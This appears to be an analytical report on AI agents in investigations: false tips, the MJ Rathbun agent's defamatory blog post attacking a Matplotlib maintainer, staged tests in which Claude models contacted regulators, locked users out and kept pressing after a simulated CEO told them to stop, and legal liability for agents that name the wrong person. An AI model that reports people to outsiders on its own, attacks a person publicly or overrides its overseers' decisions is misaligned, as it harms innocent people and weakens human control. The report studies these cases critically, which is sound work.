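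Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behavior. It says its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in testing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it is also changing how it trains its models, though it concedes that training alone is not yet enough. These changes cover Anthropic's own tests and do not restrict customers who connect Claude to a browser. The White House responded by announcing that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately, but Curi and colleagues note that it named no penalty for companies that don't.

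### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that, by his account, is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make some of Matplotlib's code faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project had reserved that task for people learning to contribute and required a human who understood the code to take responsibility for every submission.

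The agent then went through his past contributions, found that the project had accepted his own speed improvements, and looked up personal information about him elsewhere on the web. It published a blog post that named him in the title, called him a hypocrite and a gatekeeper, and claimed that he had rejected the code because he felt threatened by AI. It linked to the post in the public discussion of its code. After other people objected, it published an apology.

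Unlike the Philadelphia tip, the post drew on real research, and some of its facts were right, including that Shambaugh had made similar improvements himself. But the agent invented his motive. A reviewer who checked each fact against its source, as an investigator should, could have confirmed most of the post and still let through an unfair attack.

The agent's operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said the agent was an experiment in contributing to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. Shambaugh thought the agent had most likely acted alone, but nobody else can confirm that without the agent's full log. The operator shared the file that described the agent's personality, which included instructions not to back down when it was right and to stand up for free speech. The file didn't mention attacking anyone. A person would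 probably read such instructions as encouragement to argue a point, but an agent with its own blog could act on them by publishing.

Ars Technica, a technology news site, then published more false statements when it covered the dispute. It quoted Shambaugh saying things he had never said, because an AI tool had made up the quotations. The site retracted the article. Shambaugh also worried that an employer's agent searching for his name would find a detailed accusation with links to real pages, and might not detect that another agent had written it.

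### Staged tests of whistleblowing

Researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of whether an agent that comes across wrongdoing at work will report it to outsiders. Anthropic drew attention to this in May 2025 in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published alongside the model. In one staged scenario, the model was working for a drug company, found evidence that the company planned to falsify a clinical trial's safety data, and wrote to the Food and Drug Administration to report it. In similar tests, the model also locked users out of systems and wrote to journalists.

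The model had tools for sending messages, and its instructions told it to act boldly in service of its values. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 did this more readily than earlier models, and advised users to be careful with such instructions. It also warned that the behavior could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information. O'Reilly's *whistle blowing models* noted that other researchers had reproduced the behavior in Claude and other models, though its author knew of no case outside research. In one such test, run by the programmer Simon Willison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote to regulators and the press.

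A larger study, *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* by Kushal Agrawal, Frank Xiao and colleagues, followed in November 2025. The researchers gave agents jobs in a varied set of workplace scenarios where the files showed signs of misconduct. They counted a case as whistleblowing if the agent told someone outside the conversation, such as a regulator, without the user's instruction or knowledge. The rate varied widely between model families, so an operator who switches models may change how the agent behaves without realizing it.

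How often the same model reported someone also depended on its situation. An instruction to act morally raised the rate substantially. A more complicated task lowered it, as did extra tools and a detailed workflow, which gave the agent more obvious options than contacting a regulator. Most real investigations involve complicated tasks and many tools, so the simplest staged scenarios probably exaggerate how often an agent would report someone in practice. But an operator who tells an agent to "pursue the truth wherever it leads" may raise the rate again.

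Models may also behave differently if they realize they are being tested. Agrawal and colleagues checked for this and found less evidence of it than in comparable earlier work. In a 2026 discussion of its own staged tests, Anthropic chose its main examples from runs in which the model did not mention being tested, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that sets out how Claude should behave and why. In it, the company asks Claude to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing as an option" for now. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct could be right in principle once an agent has exhausted its other options, but says that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, that mistakes would be serious, and that society has no arrangements for handling reports from AI.

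Claude does not always drop the matter, however. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a staged scenario in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem with the company's leaders. A simulated version of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, rejected the evidence and told Claude to stop, but Claude kept raising the problem and helped an employee blow the whistle. The researchers designed the scenario to produce a conflict, so it does not show how often Claude would do this in a real workplace. Helping an employee is also safer than writing to a regulator directly, because the employee knows the company, decides whether to go ahead and can answer questions afterward.

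### The argument for letting agents report

People who commit fraud usually need help from others, and those helpers may tell someone. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in its 2024 survey that tips exposed 43% of the workplace frauds it studied, far more than any other method, and that about half of the tips came from employees. If a company replaces its bookkeepers with agents that never report anything, a dishonest owner no longer has to worry that a bookkeeper will report the fraud.

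Agents also read material that no employee would get through. An agent checking a supplier's 30,000 invoices might find that a care home was billing for residents who had died. If it tells nobody because its instructions mention only late payments, the fraud continues, and it may be years before anyone else looks. The argument for agents acting on their own initiative is strongest when someone is in immediate danger. If an agent summarizing emails found a plan to kill a named woman tomorrow, most people would want it to act.

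This is a good reason to make sure a warning reaches somebody, but a weaker one for letting the agent choose who receives it.

### False alarms, planted evidence and missing context

Serious crimes are rare among the ordinary tasks that agents do, so false alarms would outnumber real ones. Suppose that agents perform 100 million office tasks, that one in 100,000 involves a serious crime, and that agents report 90% of those crimes and wrongly report one in 1,000 of the other tasks. They would send 900 correct reports and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one report in 100 would be correct. Police would have to either investigate tens of thousands of innocent people or ignore the reports, including the 900 correct ones.

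In 2025, the research company Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine business for months at a time. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost track of a delivery and decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the machine's daily fee of $2, the model tried to report the charges to the FBI as a financial crime. Today's models would probably handle a late delivery better. The underlying mistake is harder to remove, because an agent that has misunderstood its situation can reason sensibly from that misunderstanding and conclude that a crime has occurred.

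**Planted evidence** would let people use somebody else's agent to make false accusations. If a company's agent reads incoming mail and can contact regulators, a rival needs only to send the company a forged invoice that looks like part of a bribery scheme. The regulator would then receive an accusation that seemed to come from inside the company. This would be more convincing than a report from the rival, who would have to explain how they got the document, because the agent found it in the company's own inbox.

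Agents often lack the context that would explain what they find. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photographs as child abuse. A human reviewer saw them but didn't know about the appointment, and the company reported the father. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account. An agent in an accounts department could similarly report a large cash payment without knowing that the company's lawyers had already approved it.

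Police would also have nobody to question. When a person reports a crime, an officer can ask how they know, what else they saw and whether they have a grudge, and can warn them that lying to the police is a crime. American courts distrust tips from people the police cannot identify. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous call saying a young man at a bus stop had a gun did not justify searching him, even though he did have one. An agent's message deserves no more trust than that call until a person has checked it and put their name to it.

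A government might want to require agents to look for crimes and report them. That requirement could make every office agent an instrument of the government, as an appeals court found the child protection center to be in *Ackerman*. The agents' searches could then raise the same Fourth Amendment questions as police searches.

### Three ways to handle a suspicion

An operator or developer could forbid agents to report anything. This rule is simple to state and prevents every false tip, but it fails badly in the case of the woman in danger. It also gives a dishonest operator a staff that will not report him, which, judging by the fraud examiners' figures, he could not otherwise find. There is no good reason to forbid an agent to mention a suspicion to its own operator, who needs to know what is in the file.

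Telling only the operator works well for most investigations, because the operator is usually not the suspect, knows the background and can check the sources before going to anyone else. A compliance officer who has an agent look into a supplier would want to hear about the dead residents, and could call the care home before calling the police. Telling only the operator fails when the operator is the wrongdoer, since the agent would only warn them that the evidence is visible. In Derbyshire, for example, an agent that noticed an officer fabricating evidence would have told that officer.

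A set channel with human review deals with that problem by sending the suspicion to a designated person other than the operator. In banks, an employee who suspects money laundering already tells a designated colleague, who decides whether to report it to the authorities, and the law forbids the bank to tell the customer. An agent could do the same, attaching the pages it relied on, the innocent explanations it considered and the part of its log that records how the suspicion arose. If the designated person decides to report a crime, they do so in their own name and can answer questions about it.

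Reviewers for such a channel would still have to deal with the false alarms. In the earlier example, reviewing about 101,000 reports at half an hour each would take about 50,000 hours, or roughly 25 people working for a year. That is affordable when spread over 100 million tasks at many companies. But if the reviewers passed on only one in 100 of the false reports, the police would still receive about 1,000 of them and at most 900 real ones. Banks have had trouble with this too. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, investigators followed up on a median of only 4% of the reports that large banks had filed. Limiting the channel to a short list of serious crimes would help more than asking reviewers to work faster.

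Reviewers can also withhold a warning they should have passed on. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in Canada over messages about gun violence. Its staff discussed telling the police but decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later changed its criteria for contacting the police. The decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time, since many people write violent things and very few act on them. But a reporting channel needs a different rule for threats to life than for fraud, with a reviewer available at any hour and a lower threshold for calling the police.

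For an agent that investigates people, the set channel is the best of these options when an organization runs the agent, though telling the operator is enough for routine suspicions about the subject. Someone who runs an agent at home has no compliance officer, so the only available reviewer may be the developer. Many people would reasonably object to the developer reading their files whenever its model flagged something as suspicious. In that case, the agent should tell its user and, if someone's life is at risk, urge the user to call the emergency services.

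None of these arrangements allows an agent to write to the police, a regulator or the public by itself, and the software should enforce that. Claude's instructions in Philadelphia listed forbidden actions but omitted the one that mattered. It is safer to block everything except reading and add exceptions one at a time, as an operator does when limiting the agent's sources. Software can partly do this for web traffic, because browsers normally use one kind of request to fetch a page and another to submit information for a site to store. However, some search pages use the second kind, and a few badly built sites change their records in response to the first. If a search needs an exception, the operator can approve only that site. Email, social media and blogs need no exceptions, because an investigator can send or publish the agent's findings personally.

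## Who answers for a mistake, and how it is put right

Suppose police in Toledo, Ohio, want to know who is selling stolen dental equipment from an online account. A detective gives the account to an AI agent, which reports that it belongs to Marcy Dolan, a dental hygienist. The real owner is another woman who once worked at the same practice. The detective attaches the report to his application for an arrest warrant, a judge signs the warrant, and Dolan spends two nights in jail before her lawyer clears up the mistake. By then the application is a public court record. A clinic that had offered Dolan a job finds the report online and withdraws the offer.

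The clinic probably owes Dolan nothing for withdrawing its offer, since most American employers may do so for almost any reason, though some states restrict the use of arrests that led to no conviction. She can try to recover her losses from the detective, the city, the vendor that sold the agent and the developer of its model. She would have to prove something different against each, and she could lose all four claims even though everyone agrees she is innocent.

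### Suing the detective

A federal statute, Section 1983, lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights. For a false arrest, Dolan must prove that the detective lacked probable cause. A signed warrant is normally a complete defense. To overcome it, she must show that he misstated or omitted something, deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court then removes any false statements from the application, adds the missing facts and decides whether the corrected application would still justify an arrest.

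In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff by mistake. An armed man had taken another man's car, and the victim told police that a woman he had spent the evening with was involved. Facial recognition software returned 73 candidates for the woman, an investigator narrowed them to Woodruff, and the victim picked her eight-year-old mugshot out of a lineup. The detective, LaShauntia Oliver, realized the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman on the security video was not.

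Woodruff sued Oliver and lost. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held in *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025) that a judge reviewing a warrant looks only at the application, so it did not matter that a 15-minute drive to Woodruff's house would have cleared her. The court also held that she had not shown that an officer who knows of no evidence of innocence must look for it. Oliver had read a record that mentioned a tattoo on Woodruff's arm and had seen none in the video, but Woodruff had not shown that leaving this out of the application was reckless. The ACLU (2024) had argued in a separate brief that a lineup based only on a face match is inherently suggestive. Woodruff declined to adopt that argument, so the judge did not rule on it.

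Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit over a false face match has gone better so far than Woodruff's. According to ID Tech, a Kentucky judge let it proceed, seeing "good reason" to think that the detective would not have got his warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Vizcay Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing. The two rulings are compatible. Woodruff's detective had an eyewitness as well as a face match, and the judge in that case ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. The Kentucky case is at an early stage, and the complaint says that the detective relied on the match alone.

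Dolan's chances therefore depend on what else her detective had and what he told the judge. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) is a useful model for her lawyer. It alleges that an officer omitted both the poor quality of the photograph he had searched with and a license plate search indicating that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around the time of the crime. It also alleges that the suspect was supposedly a "regular" at a local McDonald's, while Dillon lived across the state in Fort Myers.

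An agent's log would contain many such facts, but the law gives the detective a reason not to read it. Suppose the log includes a post indicating that the account's owner was in Arizona on a day when Dolan was at work. The detective is in serious trouble if he read the post and kept quiet, but probably safe if he never scrolled that far. Courts could fix this by treating failure to open the log as reckless, at least where the department's rules require officers to read it.

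Even if the detective violated her rights, he may have qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had made it clear that their conduct was unlawful. The judge in Woodruff's case noted that Oliver would probably have had immunity anyway, because nobody had cited an earlier case on similar facts. The first people whom agents wrongly identify may therefore lose suits that later victims win. The Kentucky judge refused to grant immunity at this stage, which could help Dolan because the same federal appeals court covers Kentucky and Ohio.

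### The city, and Robert Williams's settlement

Cities have no qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) they are not automatically liable for what their officers do. Dolan must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Poor training counts only if the city was deliberately indifferent to the risk, and proving that usually takes a pattern of similar mistakes. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) describes a Nevada suit that depends on this question.

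A good written policy can protect a city from blame without protecting the public. Vizcay Osorio's complaint says that his local police department allowed officers to use face matches only as leads. The policy helps him show that the detective fell short, but it would also let the city argue that the detective broke its rules.

Robert Williams did better than Woodruff by settling with the city. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 over a theft of watches, after software matched his driver's license photograph to security footage. ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* recounts his allegations that the detective misled the judge by leaving out information, and that the city had no policy on facial recognition and had not trained its officers in the risks. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a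 man as a shoplifting suspect*.

Detroit also accepted new rules, which ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* summarizes:

- Police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face match, or on a lineup that directly follows one.
- They may not hold a lineup unless independent, reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime.
- Officers must receive training, including on the technology's higher error rates for people of color.
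- The city must audit every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant.

Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that the agreement requires police and prosecutors to tell defense lawyers when they have used facial recognition as evidence. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The audit may be the most valuable term, because it can find people who don't know that software led to their arrest. A jury could have awarded Williams money but would not have reviewed those cases. The ban on relying on a lineup also addresses the weakness in Woodruff's case. Detroit police told Michigan Public that their policy after Williams's arrest had included three independent sign-offs. Three people had approved the match with Woodruff, which suggests that extra approvals help little when every reviewer compares the same two faces.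 But the settlement binds only Detroit and sets no precedent for Dolan.

### The vendor and the developer

Dolan's claims against the companies would rest mostly on state law. To prove negligence by the vendor, she would have to show that it owed a duty of care to strangers whom its product might name, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her arrest. Selling the agent without testing it on people who could not be found would be good evidence of carelessness.

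The vendor would reply that, under its contract, every finding is only a lead. That argument is weak if its sales staff promised more. It could also argue that the detective and the judge caused the arrest by making their own decisions, which is a stronger defense if the report stated its limits accurately. A vendor that ran the agent itself would be easier to sue than one that only sold the software, because its staff chose the task and delivered the accusation. If the clinic had bought the report from a vendor, Dolan might also have a claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

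The developer is the hardest to hold responsible. Nobody there has heard of Dolan, and its usage policy may have prohibited this kind of investigation. She would need to show a specific fault, for example that the developer promoted its model to police despite knowing that it tended to name someone even when the evidence didn't point to anyone. Proving that language models sometimes make things up would probably not be enough.

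### False statements that no person wrote

Dolan could also sue the companies for defamation, since the report's statement that the account was hers was false and damaging. Courts have only recently begun to apply defamation law to AI output.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, customers had canceled contracts after Google searches led them to believe that the contractor had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) reports that Google moved the case to federal court, where a judge scheduled a conference for that July. The suit's later progress is unclear. Wolf River's customers explained why they left, but a job applicant may never hear why an employer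 lost interest.

Robby Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI products, including one that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not claim that the statements are true. In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, which can now proceed to the exchange of evidence.

The ruling does not find Google liable. Delaware judges let a claim continue if the plaintiff could possibly prove it, however unlikely that is. Starbuck alleges, for instance, that Google's AI told him it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. The judge accepted for now that this might be true. Models' accounts of their own past actions are unreliable, so Starbuck will need Google's records to prove it.

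The hardest issue is whose fault counts. The parties agree for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. When the defendant is an organization, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. A newspaper's reporter and editor can be questioned about what they knew, but presumably nobody at Google read the statements before users did.

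Starbuck answers that he had warned the company. He wrote to Google on July 31 and August 12, 2025. Its legal department received the letters, and all 22 statements date from August 14 or later. Adams held that the people responsible might include the legal department, and left the question for later.

The radio host Mark Walters lost a similar case against OpenAI in Georgia in 2025. OpenAI showed that the user had seen warnings about accuracy, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known the answer would probably be false. Anyone in Dolan's position should therefore complain in writing and quote the false sentence, because a particular person at the company then knows about it. The complaint may still not be enough if the model later produces a different false accusation.

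As a private individual, Dolan has an advantage over Starbuck. In most states she needs to prove only negligence, so she could point to missing tests or ignored complaints without showing what any employee knew. But many states protect statements made to the police in good faith, and the vendor would probably claim that protection.

A company may also struggle to argue that it merely passed on other people's words. Section 230, a 1996 American statute, protects websites from liability for what their users post. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why it does not protect text that an AI model generates.

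A Munich court reached the same result in June 2026 in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The overviews had connected several companies with an alleged fraud scheme. Connor, writing for Deutsche Welle, reports that the court treated the text as a self-contained statement and rejected Google's argument that users could check the links. According to PPC Land, the overviews had combined several sources into a structure that none of them had, and some of the claims appeared in no source. An investigating agent's report can easily have the same faults.

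The court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal. German courts can issue such an order without finding anyone at fault, so they don't have to decide whose state of mind matters. An order like this could protect Dolan's next job offer, but it would not compensate her for the one she lost.

### Compensation in Europe

If the same thing had happened in Cologne, Dolan could claim compensation from the vendor under Article 82 of the GDPR. She would have to prove a breach of the regulation, some damage and a link between them. A wrong match is not always a breach, because the GDPR only requires reasonable steps to keep data accurate. But once she proves a breach that harmed her, the court presumes that the vendor was at fault unless the vendor proves otherwise. Distress can count as damage, however minor. Awards for distress tend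 to be low, like the €1,000 and €1,500 in the German employment cases described earlier, so she would probably recover more for the lost job if she could prove that she lost the offer because of the report.

A parallel right applies to the police. The EU's Court of Justice made a related claim easier in 2024, in a case brought by Marian Kočner, a Slovak businessman. Intimate messages from his phones had appeared in the press after Slovak investigators and Europol, the EU's police agency, had both held the data. The court ruled that he did not have to prove which of them had leaked it, because each was liable for the whole damage. He received €2,000 of the €100,000 he had asked for.

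The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage from defects even if they were not careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, courts can presume either point once the claimant shows that it is likely. A developer can be liable alongside the vendor if its model is a defective component of the vendor's product. Free software developed or supplied outside any business is exempt.

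However, the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Dolan's main losses were her liberty, her reputation and a job. If the arrest caused diagnosed depression, she could claim for the illness and for wages she lost because of it, but not for a job she lost because the clinic read the report.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of this gap. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that fall outside the GDPR and the Product Liability Directive therefore depend on each country's ordinary rules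 on fault.

### When everyone had a part in it

At least eight people handled the case against Woodruff before her arrest. An investigator chose her from the 73 candidates, and two colleagues approved his choice. Another detective prepared the lineup. Oliver wrote the warrant request, a captain and a prosecutor approved it, and a magistrate signed it. Each could point to somebody else's work or approval. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of situation the problem of many hands.

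Using an AI agent in an investigation adds a vendor, a developer and a program to the list of who might be blamed for a mistake, and nobody can punish the program. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap," because it seems unfair to blame people for behavior they could neither predict nor control.

This is a reasonable argument about blame, but a poor one against paying compensation. Companies already pay for their employees' mistakes at work, whether or not the directors could have predicted them. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice to a passenger. The tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay. Dolan's detective could have known that the agent sometimes produces the wrong name, even though he could not have predicted which name it would produce.

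One response to the problem of many hands is that the operator should always be held responsible for the mistake. The operator decides whether to use the agent, what to ask it and what to do with the result, and is usually the easiest party for the victim to identify. If the product was defective, the operator can try to recover the compensation it paid from the vendor, with a contract and a log to help prove its case.

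This rule would be harsh if applied to one detective. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. Some operators also can't pay or can't be found. For example, the person behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh is still anonymous.

It would be fairer to make the organization that ran the agent pay the victim, without requiring her to prove which employee made the mistake. Individual officers would pay only for dishonesty or recklessness. The European court took a similar approach in Kočner's case, but American legislatures would have to change the rules on suing cities.

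A proposal in Delaware could make it harder to find anyone who can pay damages. Claims Journal (2026) reports that officials there want to create a legal structure, the AIC, that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. Dolan could presumably sue such a firm, but would collect nothing if it had no money or insurance.

### How a subject finds out

Dolan learned about the agent's mistake because the police arrested her and her lawyer read the warrant application. Many people who are investigated never learn of a mistake about them, and Criminal Legal News warns that even defendants may not.

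Article 15 of the GDPR entitles Europeans to a copy of the data an organization holds on them, any available information about its source and, since a 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice, the names of its recipients in most cases. The organization normally has a month to reply. Police may refuse a request to protect an investigation. The person can then ask the data protection regulator to check the file, though the regulator may tell them only that it has done so.

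Americans have weaker rights. The Privacy Act of 1974 covers federal files, but agencies can exempt many investigative records. State public records laws often allow records of open investigations to be withheld. Access to privately held dossiers depends mostly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act and state privacy laws like California's.

A request should ask for the agent's log as well as its report and list the subject's old usernames, addresses and phone numbers, because an organization that searches only for "Marcy Dolan" could miss a file saved under an old username.

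### Why copies defeat correction

A correction may not reach everyone even within one police force and court. Oliver told her superiors, a magistrate and a prosecutor that Woodruff was the wrong woman. Two days after Woodruff's release, Oliver still applied for a warrant for Woodruff's phone records, without mentioning the pregnancy or the tattoo. Nine days after that, a different prosecutor told the court he had no information about a mistake. The charges lasted until March 7, almost three weeks after the arrest.

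A court order may not fully correct a mistake either. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes an innocent man, called Nick in the article, whose wrongful arrest in Jacksonville cost him $45,000. A judge ordered the case expunged, but a police report that should have been removed remained.

Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organization that corrects or deletes data must tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It can do this only if it kept a list of recipients. If 12 organizations hold the report on Dolan and each has a 90% chance of acting on a correction, the chance that all 12 do so is 0.9¹², or about 28%. A recruiter who glances at one or two websites may miss an uncorrected copy, but an agent told to find everything about her probably won't.

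Some copies are also lawful. American newspapers may generally report what a court record contained, so Dolan can ask a local news site to add that prosecutors dropped the case but usually can't force it to.

Deleting all record of a mistake can cause it to happen again. If the police erase the false match, the next agent to look at the account will find the same dental practice and may name Dolan again. It is safer to attach a short note to the account's file, saying that a person checked the match and explaining why it was wrong. The police would still hold Dolan's name, so they should ask her first and show the note only to someone who finds the same match.

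AI-generated text is even harder to correct because there may be no stored page to fix. PPC Land reports that in the Munich case, the companies sent Google a formal legal warning, but a later search still produced much the same claims.

### What an agency should publish

As soon as an agency knows that it has named the wrong person, it should correct its file and notify everyone who received the finding, even if it does not yet know what went wrong. It should also give the person a signed letter to show to employers. Within a month or so, it should publish an account of the error, leaving out the person's name unless they want the agency to clear it publicly. The account should state:

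1. What the agent reported, what was true and what the agency did as a result, with dates.
2. Which product and model version it used, and when it told the vendor and the developer.
3. What instruction the agent received, and whether its log contained evidence against the match.
4. Who reviewed the finding, by job title, and what each of them checked.
5. How many other cases relied on the same product, how many the agency has rechecked and how many were wrong.
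6. How many people and organizations received the false finding, and how many have confirmed that they corrected it.
7. What compensation the agency has offered, if the person agrees to make this public.
8. What the agency has changed, and which outside body will check that the change works.

The agency's lawyers may object that Dolan could use the account against it in court. She could, though American federal courts and most state courts do not let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence. The agency could withhold some details of her case until her claim is resolved, but it should review other cases without delay because some of the people in them may still be in jail.
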